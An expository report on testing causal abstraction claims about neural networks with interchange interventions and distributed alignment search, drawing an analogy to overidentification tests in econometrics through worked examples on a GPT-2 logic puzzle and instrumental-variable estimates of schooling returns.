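# Testing causal abstraction claims about neural networks against many implied constraints

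## Causal abstraction and the interchange intervention test

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the procedures that trained neural networks follow internally to turn inputs into outputs. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every weight and intermediate number, but there are millions or billions of them, too many for a person to understand by reading them. Researchers therefore look for a shorter description, often a small program with a few named steps. A causal abstraction claim is the claim that such a program describes, in less detail, the real chain of causes and effects inside the network. This is stronger than claiming that the program and the network give the same answers, because many programs can do that, and most of them will have nothing to do with what happens inside the network.

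*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) compares a neural network to the weather or an economy, where a few large-scale quantities can summarize many small-scale ones. A network is easier to experiment on, because a researcher can set any number inside it to any value and observe the effect, whereas nobody can rerun the weather with one air current changed.

### Causal models and a running example

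A causal model consists of variables and equations. Each variable has a set of possible values and one equation, which computes its value from the values of other variables, called its parents. Input variables have no parents, output variables have no children, and the rest are intermediate variables. The equations and the input values determine the values of all other variables. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant. The variables downstream then take the values that follow from that constant, while the variables upstream keep their original values.

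Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, supply an example small enough to follow by hand. They took GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers and about 117 million parameters, and trained it further on a logic puzzle. Each puzzle is a row of six tokens, t0 to t5, and three facts about the row matter:

- o1 is true if t2 and t4 differ.
- o2 is true if t0 and t5 differ.
- o3 is true if t1 and t3 are the same.

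The correct answer is "(o1 and o2) or o3", and the network learned to give it 99.7% of the time. Its training data contained only puzzles and answers, so it was not trained to use any particular method of computing the answer from the puzzle.

There are at least two ways to compute "(o1 and o2) or o3", because it is logically equivalent to "(o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3)". Each formula gives a candidate high-level model, a small causal model with named variables that someone proposes as a description of what the network computes. The first formula gives the and-first model, which has one intermediate variable, o4 = (o1 and o2), and outputs (o4 or o3). The second gives the or-first model, which has two intermediate variables, p = (o1 or o3) and q = (o2 or o3), and outputs (p and q).

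| o1 | o2 | o3 | o4 (and-first) | p, q (or-first) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true, true | true |
| true | true | false | true | true, true | true |
| true | false | true | false | true, true | true |
| true | false | false | false | true, false | false |
| false | true | true | false | true, true | true |
| false | true | false | false | false, true | false |
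| false | false | true | false | true, true | true |
| false | false | false | false | false, false | false |

The last column is the same for both models, so we can't tell them apart by their answers, however many puzzles we test, but we can with interventions. In the first row, all three facts are true. Forcing o4 to be false leaves the answer true, because o3 is still true and either one is enough. Forcing p to be false makes the answer false, because the or-first model's answer is true only when p and q are both true.

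### A neural network as a causal model

The same definition covers a neural network. Each neuron is a variable with a real-number value, and its equation applies a simple nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the neurons before it. In GPT-2 and similar language models, each token position has a list of numbers called a hidden state (768 numbers in GPT-2 small), which every layer updates. An intervention overwrites some of these numbers partway through the computation and then lets the remaining layers run.

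Comparing this enormous causal model with the and-first model requires an alignment map, which assigns a part of the network's internal state to each variable of the high-level model. In their 2025 statement of the theory, Geiger and colleagues build the map from two parts. The first divides the network's variables into groups, one for each high-level variable and one for everything the high-level model leaves out. The second translates the pattern of numbers in each group into a value such as "true".

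The high-level model abstracts the network under a given alignment map when two routes always lead to the same place. On one route, the researcher intervenes on the network, lets it run and translates the result. On the other, the researcher translates the input and the intervention first and then runs the high-level model. With L for the network, H for the high-level model, τ for the translation, x for an input and i for an intervention, the condition is

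τ( L with i, run on x ) = H with τ(i), run on τ(x)

for every input and for every intervention that the map can translate.

The translation is obvious for inputs and outputs, but nobody knows beforehand which patterns of 768 numbers mean "o4 is true". Geiger and colleagues use the inputs to define the translation. If a puzzle makes o4 true in the high-level model, the state that the network produces at the aligned site on that puzzle counts as "o4 is true". (If two puzzles produced the same state but different values of o4, the claim would fail immediately.) A state that no input produces has no translation. The tests therefore use only states that the network reaches on some input, and they intervene by copying such a state into a run on another input.

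### One interchange intervention

In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on one input (the base) but replaces part of its internal state with the state that another input (the source) produces at the same site.

Suppose we claim that a certain site in the network holds o4. Let the base be the row K R M S M P. Its t2 and t4 are both M, so o1 is false. K and P differ, so o2 is true, and R and S differ, so o3 is false. The correct answer is false. Let the source be K R M S N P, which differs only in t4. This makes o1 true and leaves o2 and o3 unchanged, so the correct answer is true.

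The researcher first runs the network on the source and saves the hidden state at the site. The researcher then runs the network on the base, replaces the hidden state at the site with the saved one, and lets the later layers compute an answer from this mixture. The same swap in the and-first model sets o4 to its source value, true, and leaves o3 at its base value, false. Since (true or false) is true, the network should now answer "true" to a puzzle whose correct answer is "false" if the claim is correct. If it still answers "false", the claim's prediction is wrong.

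If the network answers "true", that is some evidence for the claim. But the or-first model, with the site holding p, also predicts "true", because p is true on the source and q is true on the base, where o2 makes it true. The swap therefore doesn't help to choose between the two claims.

The source K R M S N K distinguishes the two models. Its first and last tokens match, so o1 is true, o2 and o3 are false, and the answer is false. The and-first model carries over o4 = false and predicts "false". The or-first model carries over p = true, combines it with the base's q = true, and predicts "true", even though the base and the source each have the answer "false" without the swap. A base and source form a separating pair when two rival hypotheses predict different outputs after the swap.

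### Interchange intervention accuracy

Because a single interchange intervention provides little evidence, researchers run many and measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. *PLOT* (2026), which proposes a way to locate high-level variables inside a network, uses this definition and calculates the share over the evaluated base and source pairs. Li and colleagues use a slightly different convention, counting a pair as a success only if the swap works for every variable in the high-level model. They also first discard puzzles that the network gets wrong, so that a failed swap is evidence against the interpretation and not just a sign that the network is bad at the task.

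A network can perform its task perfectly and still have an IIA below 100%. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two hidden neurons. The network computes "and" for two inputs, coded as 1 for true and 0 for false, and answers "true" when its hidden neurons add up to more than 1. It is right on all four possible inputs. The claim under test is that the first neuron holds the first input and the second neuron holds the second. The first neuron has the value 0.45 on the input (true, false), and the second neuron has the value 0.5 on (false, true). One swap puts the first neuron's value from (true, false) into a run on (false, true). The high-level model then has two true inputs and predicts "true", but the network adds 0.45 and 0.5, gets 0.95, and answers "false". There are 32 possible swaps, one for each of the 16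 ordered pairs of inputs and each of the two variables. The network disagrees with the high-level model on six of them, so its IIA is 81.25%.

A given percentage is harder to interpret. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) write in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that a perfect IIA for all variables indicates that every possible intervention has the same effect in both models. That holds if the researcher has tried every pair of base and source inputs. This is feasible for a toy network in the 2025 theory paper, which has 81 possible inputs and therefore 6,561 pairs, or 531,441 combinations when two sources supply two variables at once. Geiger and colleagues noted in 2022 that language models have so many pairs that researchers often settle for a random sample.

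Scores below 100% are even harder to interpret. In the logic puzzle, suppose that o1, o2 and o3 are each true half the time, independently, so that the eight rows of the table are equally common. There are 64 possible pairs of base and source rows. The claims "the site holds o4" and "the site holds p" predict the same output for 44 of these pairs and different outputs for the other 20. So if the site really holds o4, the false claim about p still has an IIA of 69%, even without any tuning in its favor.

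### Distributed alignment search

The tuning happens in the choice of alignment map. Researchers first assumed that each high-level variable sits in its own set of neurons, and they tried many candidate sets. But there is no particular reason to expect a network to store one concept per neuron, and a variable can be fully present while spread across several neurons.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with another tiny network for "and". Its weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" when its two hidden neurons add up to more than 1.8. The input (0, 1) produces the hidden state (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) produces (0.60, 1.28). With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the first neuron gives (0.60, 0.94). These add up to 1.54, so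 the network answers "false" where the high-level model predicts "true". The swap fails because the network encodes the first input along a direction 20 degrees away from the first neuron's axis. Rotating both hidden states back by 20 degrees before the swap recovers (0, 1) and (1, 1). Swapping the first coordinate then gives (1, 1), which rotates forward to (0.60, 1.28). The sum is now 1.88, and the network answers "true".

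In this toy the right angle is known. In a real network it has to come from somewhere, and the method of the 2023 paper, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns it:

1. The researcher picks a site, a high-level variable, and a number k, the count of dimensions that should hold the variable.
2. The network runs on a base and a source, which gives two hidden states at the site, h_b and h_s.
3. A matrix R, whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length one, selects a k-dimensional subspace. The swap replaces the base's coordinates in that subspace with the source's and leaves the rest of the hidden state alone.
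4. The network finishes its run on the base from this altered state. The high-level model carries out the matching swap, and a loss function (cross-entropy) measures how far the network's output is from the high-level model's.
5. Gradient descent adjusts R to make the loss smaller. The network's weights and the high-level model's equations stay frozen.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat over many pairs, until the outputs after the swap match the high-level model as closely as the search can make them.

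Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, write the swap in step 3 as one formula:

h′ = h_b + R(Rᵀh_s − Rᵀh_b)

Here Rᵀh gives the k coordinates of h in the chosen subspace. The term in brackets is therefore the difference between source and base within that subspace, and R turns it back into a change to the full hidden state. When several variables share a site, each gets its own subspace. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the result as an invertible change of coordinates that splits the hidden state into one block per high-level variable and one extra block for activity that doesn't affect behavior.

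For the logic puzzle, Li and colleagues set k to 1, because a true-or-false variable should need only one direction. They trained a separate direction for each candidate layer and token position, making five passes over the data for each. For o4, they found a near-perfect match at token position 81 in layer 7. They concluded from this and further swaps that the network follows the and-first model.

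The alignment map that earns a high IIA is therefore usually fitted to the same kind of data later used to test it. The training loss in DAS is a smooth stand-in for IIA, and the high-level model under test supplies the target answers. The main result tables of Geiger and colleagues from 2023 even give IIA on the training data, taking the best of three runs. Feucht and colleagues keep separate test data, but they try every subspace size up to 8 or 16 and carry forward the subspace with the best test IIA. Fresh pairs protect against an R that has only memorized the old ones. They offer less protection against an R that produces the right outputs by a route other than the hypothesized one, since that route will usually work on the fresh pairs too.

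The freedom DAS has in its search depends on the size of R. With k = 1 in GPT-2 small, R is a single column of 768 numbers. With k = 8 in Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Feucht and colleagues studied, it is eight columns of 4,096. Geiger and colleagues investigated this freedom by running DAS on networks with random weights, which solved their task no better than a coin flip. DAS could not raise the IIA at all in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. In their 2023 paper, they treat the experiment as a check that DAS cannot build entirely new behavior out of random structure. The rise in the larger networks seems less reassuring, though a rotation is at least a fairly rigid kind of map. A theorem shows that the fit can become trivial if the map's form is unrestricted.

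### From the 2021 method to current practice

The procedure developed over about four years, largely in one group at Stanford. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) set out three stages: state a high-level model, search for an alignment, and verify it with interchange interventions. Their opening example is a network that adds three numbers, perhaps by adding the first two and then the third. If it does, copying the state for the first sum from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3) should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

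The main alternative at the time was probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier to read information off a hidden state. The 2021 paper's objection to probing is that a probe can find information the network never uses. An interchange intervention avoids this problem because swapping unused information doesn't change the network's output. The paper's case study compared two networks on a hard test of whether one sentence follows from another. BERT, a pretrained language model, scored 88.5% and partly realized the proposed logical structure, while a simpler network scored 46% and showed none of it.

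The 2022 paper with the "and" network proposed IIA as the measure of partial success. It also turned the test into a training method that changes the network's weights until its swaps agree with a chosen causal model. DAS followed in 2023. A few months later, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, replaced the manual search for the subspace's size with boundaries learned during training, and applied the method to the language model Alpaca. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits this step with making interchange interventions practical outside small controlled settings. The journal version of the theory appeared in May 2025, more than two years after its submission. It widened the definition of an intervention to include swaps in a rotated space, and it redescribed in terms of causal abstraction many other interpretability methods, including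 activation patching, causal scrubbing, sparse autoencoders and steering.

Recent work applies the test to questions that, like the logic puzzle, can be solved in different ways with the same answer. To find the month six months after August, a language model could move around a twelve-month circle, or it could add 6 and 8 to get 14 and convert 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant state from such month questions into plain addition problems. If Llama-3.1-8B computes on the circle, there should be no 14 to copy. In over 60% of the swaps, the model gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and it never answered with a month. They conclude that the model uses ordinary addition and then converts the result to a month.

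There is not always a swap that separates the rivals this cleanly, and a perfect score does not make up for the lack of one. In the second experiment of the 2023 DAS paper, a version of BERT judged sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The high-level model had a variable for whether one word entails the other, and DAS found a subspace for that variable with an IIA of 100%. Geiger and colleagues then trained a second rotation inside that subspace and found that the subspace split almost perfectly into the identity of the first word and the identity of the second. The first round of swaps had not revealed that the subspace held the two words, from which later layers could still work out entailment, rather than a stored judgment about entailment.

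They caught it because they thought to look for that particular alternative. In most studies, researchers don't have a complete list of alternatives. Their evidence for an interpretation is a long run of swaps that came out as predicted, using an alignment map chosen to produce those results. When a high-level model passes many such tests, how likely is it that a false one would have passed too?

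## Overidentification tests in econometrics

Econometricians, who apply statistics to economic data, faced a version of this problem decades before large neural networks existed. Some of their causal models imply more constraints than are needed to estimate the model's unknown numbers, and researchers can use the extra constraints to test the model. Sargan (1958) proposed the best-known test of this kind in *The Estimation of Economic Relationships using Instrumental Variables*. It is for researchers who want to estimate a causal effect but cannot run an experiment.

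### Instruments and the ratio estimate

Suppose we want to know how much an extra year of schooling adds to hourly wages. People with more schooling earn more on average, but many of them would have earned more anyway, because they come from richer families or are good at things that both schools and employers reward. A variable that affects both the cause and the outcome, such as family wealth, is called a confounder. A simple comparison of wages mixes the effect of schooling with the effects of confounders. Researchers can adjust for the confounders they have measured, but they have rarely measured all of them.

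An instrument is a variable that shifts the cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. In a well-known study from 1991, Angrist and Krueger used the quarter of the year in which people were born as an instrument for schooling. Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, mention this study along with others that used restaurant prices as an instrument for calorie intake and genetic variants as an instrument for body mass index. They list the conditions that an instrument has to meet:

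- Relevance: the instrument is associated with the cause.
- Exclusion: the instrument has no effect on the outcome except through the cause.
- Exchangeability: nothing else links the instrument to the outcome, such as a confounder that they share.

A researcher can check relevance directly by testing whether the cause varies with the instrument. Exclusion and exchangeability are harder to check because they concern unmeasured paths and confounders. An instrument that meets both conditions is valid. Researchers usually have to argue for validity from background knowledge, and these arguments are often contested, including those for quarter of birth.

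Now imagine a lottery that awards scholarships at random. Winners get 2 more years of schooling than losers on average, and later earn $4 an hour more. If the scholarship affects wages only through schooling, those 2 years must account for the whole $4, so each year is worth $2. The estimate is a ratio:

effect of schooling on wages = (effect of the instrument on wages) / (effect of the instrument on schooling)

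When the exclusion restriction fails, the instrument has a direct effect γ on the outcome. If β is the true effect of the cause on the outcome and π is the instrument's effect on the cause, the instrument's total effect on the outcome is βπ + γ. *Detecting Individual and Global Horizontal Pleiotropy in Mendelian Randomization* uses this decomposition for genetic instruments. The estimate divides this total effect by π, which gives β + γ/π. It is therefore wrong by γ/π, and this error doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

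Living near a college could be such an instrument. Suppose it adds 1 year of schooling, which raises pay by $2 an hour, but college towns also have better-paid jobs, which add another $1 an hour regardless of schooling. People who live near a college then earn $3 an hour more, and the ratio is 3 when the true effect is 2.

A researcher with only this instrument could not notice this. Schooling goes up by 1 year, wages go up by $3, and an effect of $3 per year of schooling fits these two numbers perfectly. Whatever the two numbers were, some effect would fit them perfectly, as long as the instrument changed schooling at all. *Bootstrap Tests for Overidentification in Linear Regression Models* (Davidson and MacKinnon, 2015) describes this as one identifying restriction that cannot be tested. The researcher has used the only available constraint to obtain the estimate.

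### The constraint that a second instrument adds

Using both instruments gives the researcher two ratios. If both instruments are valid, and a year of schooling has the same effect whichever instrument caused it, the ratios should be equal. They are 2 and 3, so something in the model is wrong. The requirement that the ratios be equal is a surplus constraint, meaning one left over after the researcher has fitted the free parameters. Econometricians call it an overidentifying restriction.

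Let m be the number of instruments and c the number of causes whose effects we want to estimate. Each instrument supplies one constraint, and each cause has one unknown effect. If m equals c, the model is exactly identified and has no surplus constraints. If m is larger than c, the model is overidentified and has m − c surplus constraints, so five instruments for two causes leave three.

According to *Machine-Learning-Powered Specification Testing in Linear Instrumental Variable Models* (2025), researchers commonly have only as many instruments as causes, which leaves no surplus instrument. They can create one by squaring an existing instrument. If distance from a college is unrelated to everything else that affects wages, then so is distance squared, and both should lead to the same estimate. This adds a constraint without new data, but it requires a stronger assumption. A plain linear analysis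 assumes that distance has no linear correlation with the unmeasured influences on wages, while the squared version also assumes that certain curved relationships are absent.

Estimates contain sampling error, so two ratios will never be exactly equal even if both instruments are valid. A test needs a statistical model to distinguish a real disagreement from this noise.

### Two-stage least squares

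The standard model has two equations:

y = Xβ + u

X = ZΠ + V

Here y lists the outcome for each of n people. X has one column for each cause, and Z has one for each instrument. β contains the causal effects we want to estimate, and Π contains the effects of the instruments on the causes. The error term u contains everything else that affects the outcome, including the unmeasured confounders, and V contains everything else that affects the causes. Confounding means X and u are correlated. A valid instrument is uncorrelated with u. The better-paid jobs in college towns are part of u, so living near a college is correlated with u and is not a valid instrument.

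Arellano (1992), in *Generalized Method of Moments and Optimal Instruments*, explains what happens when there are more instruments than causes. Each instrument gives an equation requiring it to be uncorrelated with y − Xb, where b is our estimate of β. With m equations and only c unknowns, no single b solves all of them in a real sample, and different subsets of c equations give different answers. The usual compromise is two-stage least squares:

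1. Regress each cause on all the instruments, and keep the predicted values X̂. In our example, this predicts each person's schooling from whether they won the scholarship and whether they live near a college.
2. Regress the outcome on the predicted values. The coefficients are the estimates b.

The prediction in the first stage contains only the variation in schooling that comes from the instruments, so if the instruments are valid, it leaves the confounders behind. In symbols,

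X̂ = Z(ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀX and b = (X̂ᵀX̂)⁻¹X̂ᵀy

With one instrument and one cause, b is the ratio from before. With more instruments, b is a weighted average of their ratios, with more weight on instruments that move the cause more.

### The Sargan and Hansen statistics

If all the instruments are valid, the part of the outcome that the fitted model leaves unexplained should be unrelated to any of them. The Sargan test checks this. The researcher computes the residuals û = y − Xb, regresses them on all the instruments, and multiplies the share of variation explained by the sample size. As Baum, Schaffer and Stillman (2003), in *Instrumental variables and GMM*, write it,

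S = ûᵀZ(ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀû / (ûᵀû/n)

The numerator measures how much of the residuals the instruments can predict. The denominator is the variance of the residuals, which puts the result on a standard scale.

When the model is right and the sample is large, S follows a chi-squared distribution with m − c degrees of freedom. This is the distribution of a sum of m − c squared, independent, standard normal variables, so its average is m − c. Researchers usually reject the model if S exceeds the distribution's 95th percentile. This critical value is 3.84 for one degree of freedom and 7.81 for three. The probability of rejecting a true hypothesis, here 5%, is called the size of the test.

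Although there are m instruments to check, the test has only m − c degrees of freedom because the residuals come from a fitted model. Two-stage least squares chooses b so that c combinations of the m constraints hold exactly in the sample, whether or not they hold in the world, and only the other m − c combinations can fail. In an exactly identified model, the fit uses every constraint, so S is zero for any data and gives no evidence that the constraints hold.

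The Sargan statistic relies on the error term having the same variance for everyone, which is often false. Wages could easily vary more among people with a lot of schooling, for example. Hansen (1982), in *Large Sample Properties of Generalized Method of Moments Estimators*, removed this requirement and also the requirement that the model be linear. Hansen's method needs only a list of quantities that should average zero at the true parameter values. If ḡ is the list of their sample averages at the estimated values, then

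J = n ḡᵀWḡ

where W is the inverse of the estimated covariance matrix of the quantities, so that noisier ones count for less and correlated ones don't count twice. For instruments, each quantity is an instrument multiplied by the error. With equal error variances, J reduces to S. The degrees of freedom come from the same subtraction, the number of constraints minus the number of parameters, and Hansen's explanation is the one above: estimation sets some combinations of the constraints to zero, while the rest "ought to be close to zero but are not actually set to zero".

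### A bad instrument caught and missed

Geneticists use a version of this test that we can work out by hand. In Mendelian randomization, each instrument is a genetic variant, and a study may have dozens of them. Bowden, Del Greco M and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the accuracy of two-sample summary-data Mendelian randomization*, start from the fact that the variants' ratios should all agree if the variants are valid instruments and the other modeling assumptions hold. They measure disagreement with Cochran's Q statistic. If the instruments are uncorrelated with each other, and if we ignore the error in their estimated effects on the cause, it is

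Q = sum over instruments of (effect on outcome − b × effect on cause)² / (standard error of effect on outcome)²

The best single estimate is the b that minimizes Q. Suppose that the estimated effects of the scholarship and the college equal their true effects, and that both effects on wages have the same standard error. We then minimize (4 − 2b)² + (3 − b)². The derivative is zero when 10b = 22, so b is 2.2. Averaging the ratios 2 and 3 with weights of 4 to 1 gives the same number, because the scholarship changes schooling twice as much as the college does and each weight is proportional to the square of the effect on schooling.

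| | Scholarship (instrument 1) | Nearby college (instrument 2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on schooling | 2 | 1 | |
| Effect on wages | 4 | 3 | |
| Direct effect on wages (unknown to the researcher) | 0 | 1 | |
| Ratio | 2 | 3 | |
| Effect on wages predicted by b = 2.2 | 4.4 | 2.2 | |
| Prediction error | −0.4 | 0.8 | |
| Contribution to Q, standard errors of 0.1 | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Contribution to Q, standard errors of 0.5 | 0.64 | 2.56 | 3.2 |

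Two instruments and one cause leave one degree of freedom, so the critical value is 3.84. With standard errors of 0.1, Q is 80 and the test rejects the model. With standard errors of 0.5, Q is 3.2 and the test misses the bad instrument. The two cases differ only in the precision of the data. The estimate is 2.2 in both, and the direct effect of the college is the same size. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the researcher would need 25 times as many people to reduce them from 0.5 to 0.1.

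The result of 3.2 also depended partly on our assumption that the estimates exactly equaled the true effects. If the researcher repeated the study many times with standard errors of 0.5, the estimates would vary, and the test would reject in about 43% of the repetitions. This percentage is the test's power against this flaw, meaning the probability that it rejects the hypothesis when the flaw makes it false.

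Ignoring the error in the first stage inflates Q. *A data-adaptive method for investigating effect heterogeneity with high-dimensional covariates* gives a formula that includes this error by adding b² times the squared standard error of the effect on the cause to each denominator. If the effects on schooling also had standard errors of 0.1, Q would fall from 80 to about 14, which is still a clear rejection. The inflation becomes serious with weak instruments, which barely move the cause.

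A large individual contribution does not show that an instrument is invalid. With standard errors of 0.1, the scholarship contributes 16, far above the 3.84 that Bowden and colleagues mention as a possible threshold for a single instrument, even though the scholarship is valid. It no longer fits because the college has pulled the estimate away from 2. The researcher would see the same four effects if a year of schooling were worth $3, the college were a valid instrument, and the scholarship directly lowered wages by $2.

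### The rank form

We can state the surplus constraint without b or the error term by using a matrix with one row for each instrument. The first column contains the instruments' effects on the outcome, and each of the other columns contains their effects on one cause. If the instruments affect the outcome only through the causes, the first column must be a weighted sum of the others, with the causal effects as the weights, so the matrix doesn't have full column rank.

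For the scholarship and the college, the rows are (4, 2) and (3, 1). With only one cause, the first column is redundant if it is a multiple of the second, which would make the determinant zero. The determinant is 4 × 1 − 2 × 3 = −2, so the matrix has full column rank and the model is wrong. Without the direct effect of the college, the rows would be (4, 2) and (2, 1), the determinant would be zero, and the first column would be the second multiplied by the causal effect, 2.

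*Overidentification testing with weak instruments and heteroskedasticity* (Lane and Windmeijer, 2025) sets up the test this way, with rank c as the null hypothesis and rank c + 1 as the alternative. Sampling error gives almost any estimated matrix full rank, as Arellano points out, so the test checks whether the estimated matrix is further from reduced rank than chance would explain. With strong instruments, the rank test that Lane and Windmeijer study gives nearly the same results as Hansen's J.

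### What the null hypothesis is

Textbooks and papers usually write the null hypothesis of an overidentification test as E[zu] = 0, or in words, every instrument is uncorrelated with the error term. This sounds like the claim that all the instruments are valid. But u is the outcome minus the causal effect times the cause, and nobody knows the causal effect. The test has to replace it with an estimate obtained from the same instruments. For one cause, what it can actually check is this:

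There is some number b such that, for every instrument, the effect on the outcome equals b times the effect on the cause.

This statement can hold even if b is not the causal effect. Lane and Windmeijer treat E[zu] = 0 and reduced rank as equivalent, which is correct if β is whatever number solves the equations. If β is the causal effect, E[zu] = 0 is sufficient for reduced rank but not necessary, because invalid instruments also produce a matrix of reduced rank when their ratios are all wrong by the same amount. For example, if the scholarship had a direct effect of $2 on wages, both ratios would be 3.

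*A cautionary note on tests of overidentifying restrictions* (Parente and Santos Silva, 2012) concludes that the tests give little information about whether the constraints of the underlying economic model hold, and none about whether the data can identify the parameters of interest. *Which null hypothesis do overidentification restrictions actually test?* (De Blander, 2008) shows that the test becomes consistent if the null hypothesis is reformulated, meaning that its power approaches 100% as the sample grows. The Sargan test is consistent against disagreement between the instruments but not against invalidity, because more data will not make ratios disagree if they are all wrong by the same amount.

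Agreement can also be misleading when neither instrument has a direct effect. Tsao and colleagues study causes that are sums of different components, as years of schooling are. Suppose that a year of academic schooling adds $3 to the hourly wage and a year of vocational schooling adds $1, and that both of our instruments lead people to take equal amounts of each. Both ratios are then 2, and the surplus constraint holds. But if a government relied on this result to add a year of vocational schooling, the hourly wage would rise by $1, not $2. The two estimates match because both instruments produce the same mixture of schooling, but the effect of a year of schooling has no single value because it depends on the kind of schooling.

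### Why papers report a pass as support

Economists have long known this, but applied papers still present passing the test as evidence that their instruments are valid. This is partly because the formal null hypothesis is that the instruments are valid, and people easily mistake failing to reject it for confirming it, as they do with many other statistical tests.

Another part is professional habit. Baum and colleagues wrote a widely available program for the statistics package Stata that prints the test result along with the estimates. They recommend the test as a standard diagnostic for any overidentified model, and they cite Sargan's view that regression analysis without such testing is a "pious fraud". This is a good argument for running the test, since a failure reveals a problem the researcher needs to know about, but a weaker one for trusting a model that passes. The blogger afrakt,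 who has published studies that use instruments, writes in *Overidentification tests* of no longer considering the tests worth much but still running them when reviewers demand them. afrakt concedes that a pass may convince some reviewers but thinks it shouldn't.

Researchers also have little else to report in support of their instruments. Lane and Windmeijer call the validity of instruments "impossible to test directly", and a partial numerical test probably looks better in a paper than another paragraph defending an instrument such as living near a college.

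Still, a pass can be evidence that the instruments are valid. In the example, with standard errors of 0.5, two valid instruments would pass 95% of the time, while the scholarship and the college would pass 57% of the time. If these were the only two possibilities and we initially thought them equally likely, a pass should raise our confidence in the instruments from 50% to about 63%. With standard errors of 0.1, the flawed pair would almost never pass, so a pass would nearly rule out that possibility. If instead the alternative is that both ratios are wrong by the same amount, the flawed pair would also pass 95% of the time, so a pass should leave our confidence at 50% however precise the data are.

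## The constraints that a causal abstraction implies

A high-level model and an alignment map together predict the network's output after every interchange intervention, much as a set of valid instruments implies that all the ratios will agree. In both cases, researchers fit some free quantities to the data and check whether the remaining predictions hold. The table shows which parts of the two tests correspond. The correspondence is this report's own analogy, not a theorem from either field, and it is inexact in several ways.

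| Overidentification test | Test of a causal abstraction |
|---|---|
| Instrument, such as a scholarship | Interchange intervention with a chosen source |
| Cause, such as schooling | Variable of the high-level model, such as o4 |
| Outcome, such as wages | The network's output |
| Causal effect b, fitted to the data | Alignment map, fitted to the data |
| Relevance: the instrument changes the cause | The swap changes the variable |
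| Exclusion: the instrument affects the outcome only through the cause | The swapped state affects the output only through the variable |
| Surplus constraint: the ratios agree | The output matches a prediction that the fit did not guarantee |

Econometricians can count surplus constraints by subtracting the number of fitted parameters from the number of constraints, but this doesn't work for an alignment map. The direction that Li and colleagues fitted for o4 in GPT-2 small has 768 numbers, but the layers after it are not linear, and each swap yields only "true" or "false". So those 768 numbers might be able to satisfy far more than 768 predictions, or fewer.

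### 64 constraints in the logic puzzle

The 64 pairs of base and source rows in the logic puzzle are few enough to list. Three letters represent each row, so TFT means o1 is true, o2 is false and o3 is true.

If the site holds o4 = (o1 and o2), the output after a swap should be true when o4 is true in the source or o3 is true in the base. If the site holds p = (o1 or o3), the output should be true when p is true in the source and q = (o2 or o3) is true in the base. Sorting the pairs by base shows where the predictions differ:

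| Base | Prediction if the site holds o4 | Prediction if the site holds p | Sources for which they differ | Separating pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT, TFT, FTT, FFT | true | p of the source | FTF, FFF | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| TTF, FTF | o4 of the source | p of the source | TFT, TFF, FTT, FFT | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| TFF, FFF | o4 of the source | false | TTT, TTF | 2 × 2 = 4 |

The last column adds up to the 20 separating pairs, even though the two formulas agree on all 8 ordinary inputs.

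If the site holds o4, 12 of the 64 constraints require the answer to change, and the other 52 require it to stay the same. In 40 of those 52, the base and the source have the same value of o4. In the remaining 12, o4 changes, but o3 is true in the base and keeps the answer true. Both kinds of constraint can expose a false claim, because the o4 claim predicts a change in 8 of the 20 separating pairs and no change in the other 12.

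The mixture of the two kinds has a large effect on IIA. Suppose a researcher claims that a site holds o4, and consider four things that the site might really hold:

| What the site really holds | IIA, all 64 pairs | 12 pairs where the answer must change | 52 pairs where it must not | Average of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| p | 69% | 33% | 77% | 55% |
| Nothing that the network uses | 81% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
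| All three facts | 63% | 75% | 60% | 67% |

A site that has no effect on the answer scores 81%, because most of the constraints require the answer to stay the same. A site that holds all the information does well on the constraints that require the answer to change, but worse on the rest. As Asiaee points out about patching experiments, the reported number is an average over a population of tests that the researcher chooses.

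This problem also occurs in real benchmarks. In indirect object identification (IOI), a standard test case, a language model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave a drink to someone, and has to supply "Mary". *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) reports that doing nothing scores within a point of the ceiling for one of the two variables in a current IOI benchmark. One remedy is to report scores for the two kinds of constraint separately. *PLOT* does this in a task about whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, with one score for swaps that change the variable and another for swaps that leave it fixed. Both scores were about 99%, which an idle site could not achieve.

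### Constraints of no change

In December 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* built a whole test out of constraints of no change. A hypothesis about a network names the parts that matter for some behavior and the feature that each part represents. It therefore permits two kinds of replacement:

- The researcher can replace the state of a named part with its state on any other input where the feature has the same value.
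- The researcher can replace everything that the hypothesis calls irrelevant with states from random inputs.

The algorithm starts at the output and works backward, making as many permitted replacements as it can in a single run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

For the claim that a site holds o4, the first kind of replacement corresponds to the 40 pairs with matching values of o4. Ten of these are separating pairs, so the test could reveal that the site holds p instead. An idle site would pass all 40, but the second kind of replacement is meant to detect it. If the network stores o4 elsewhere, the random states overwrite it there and performance drops.

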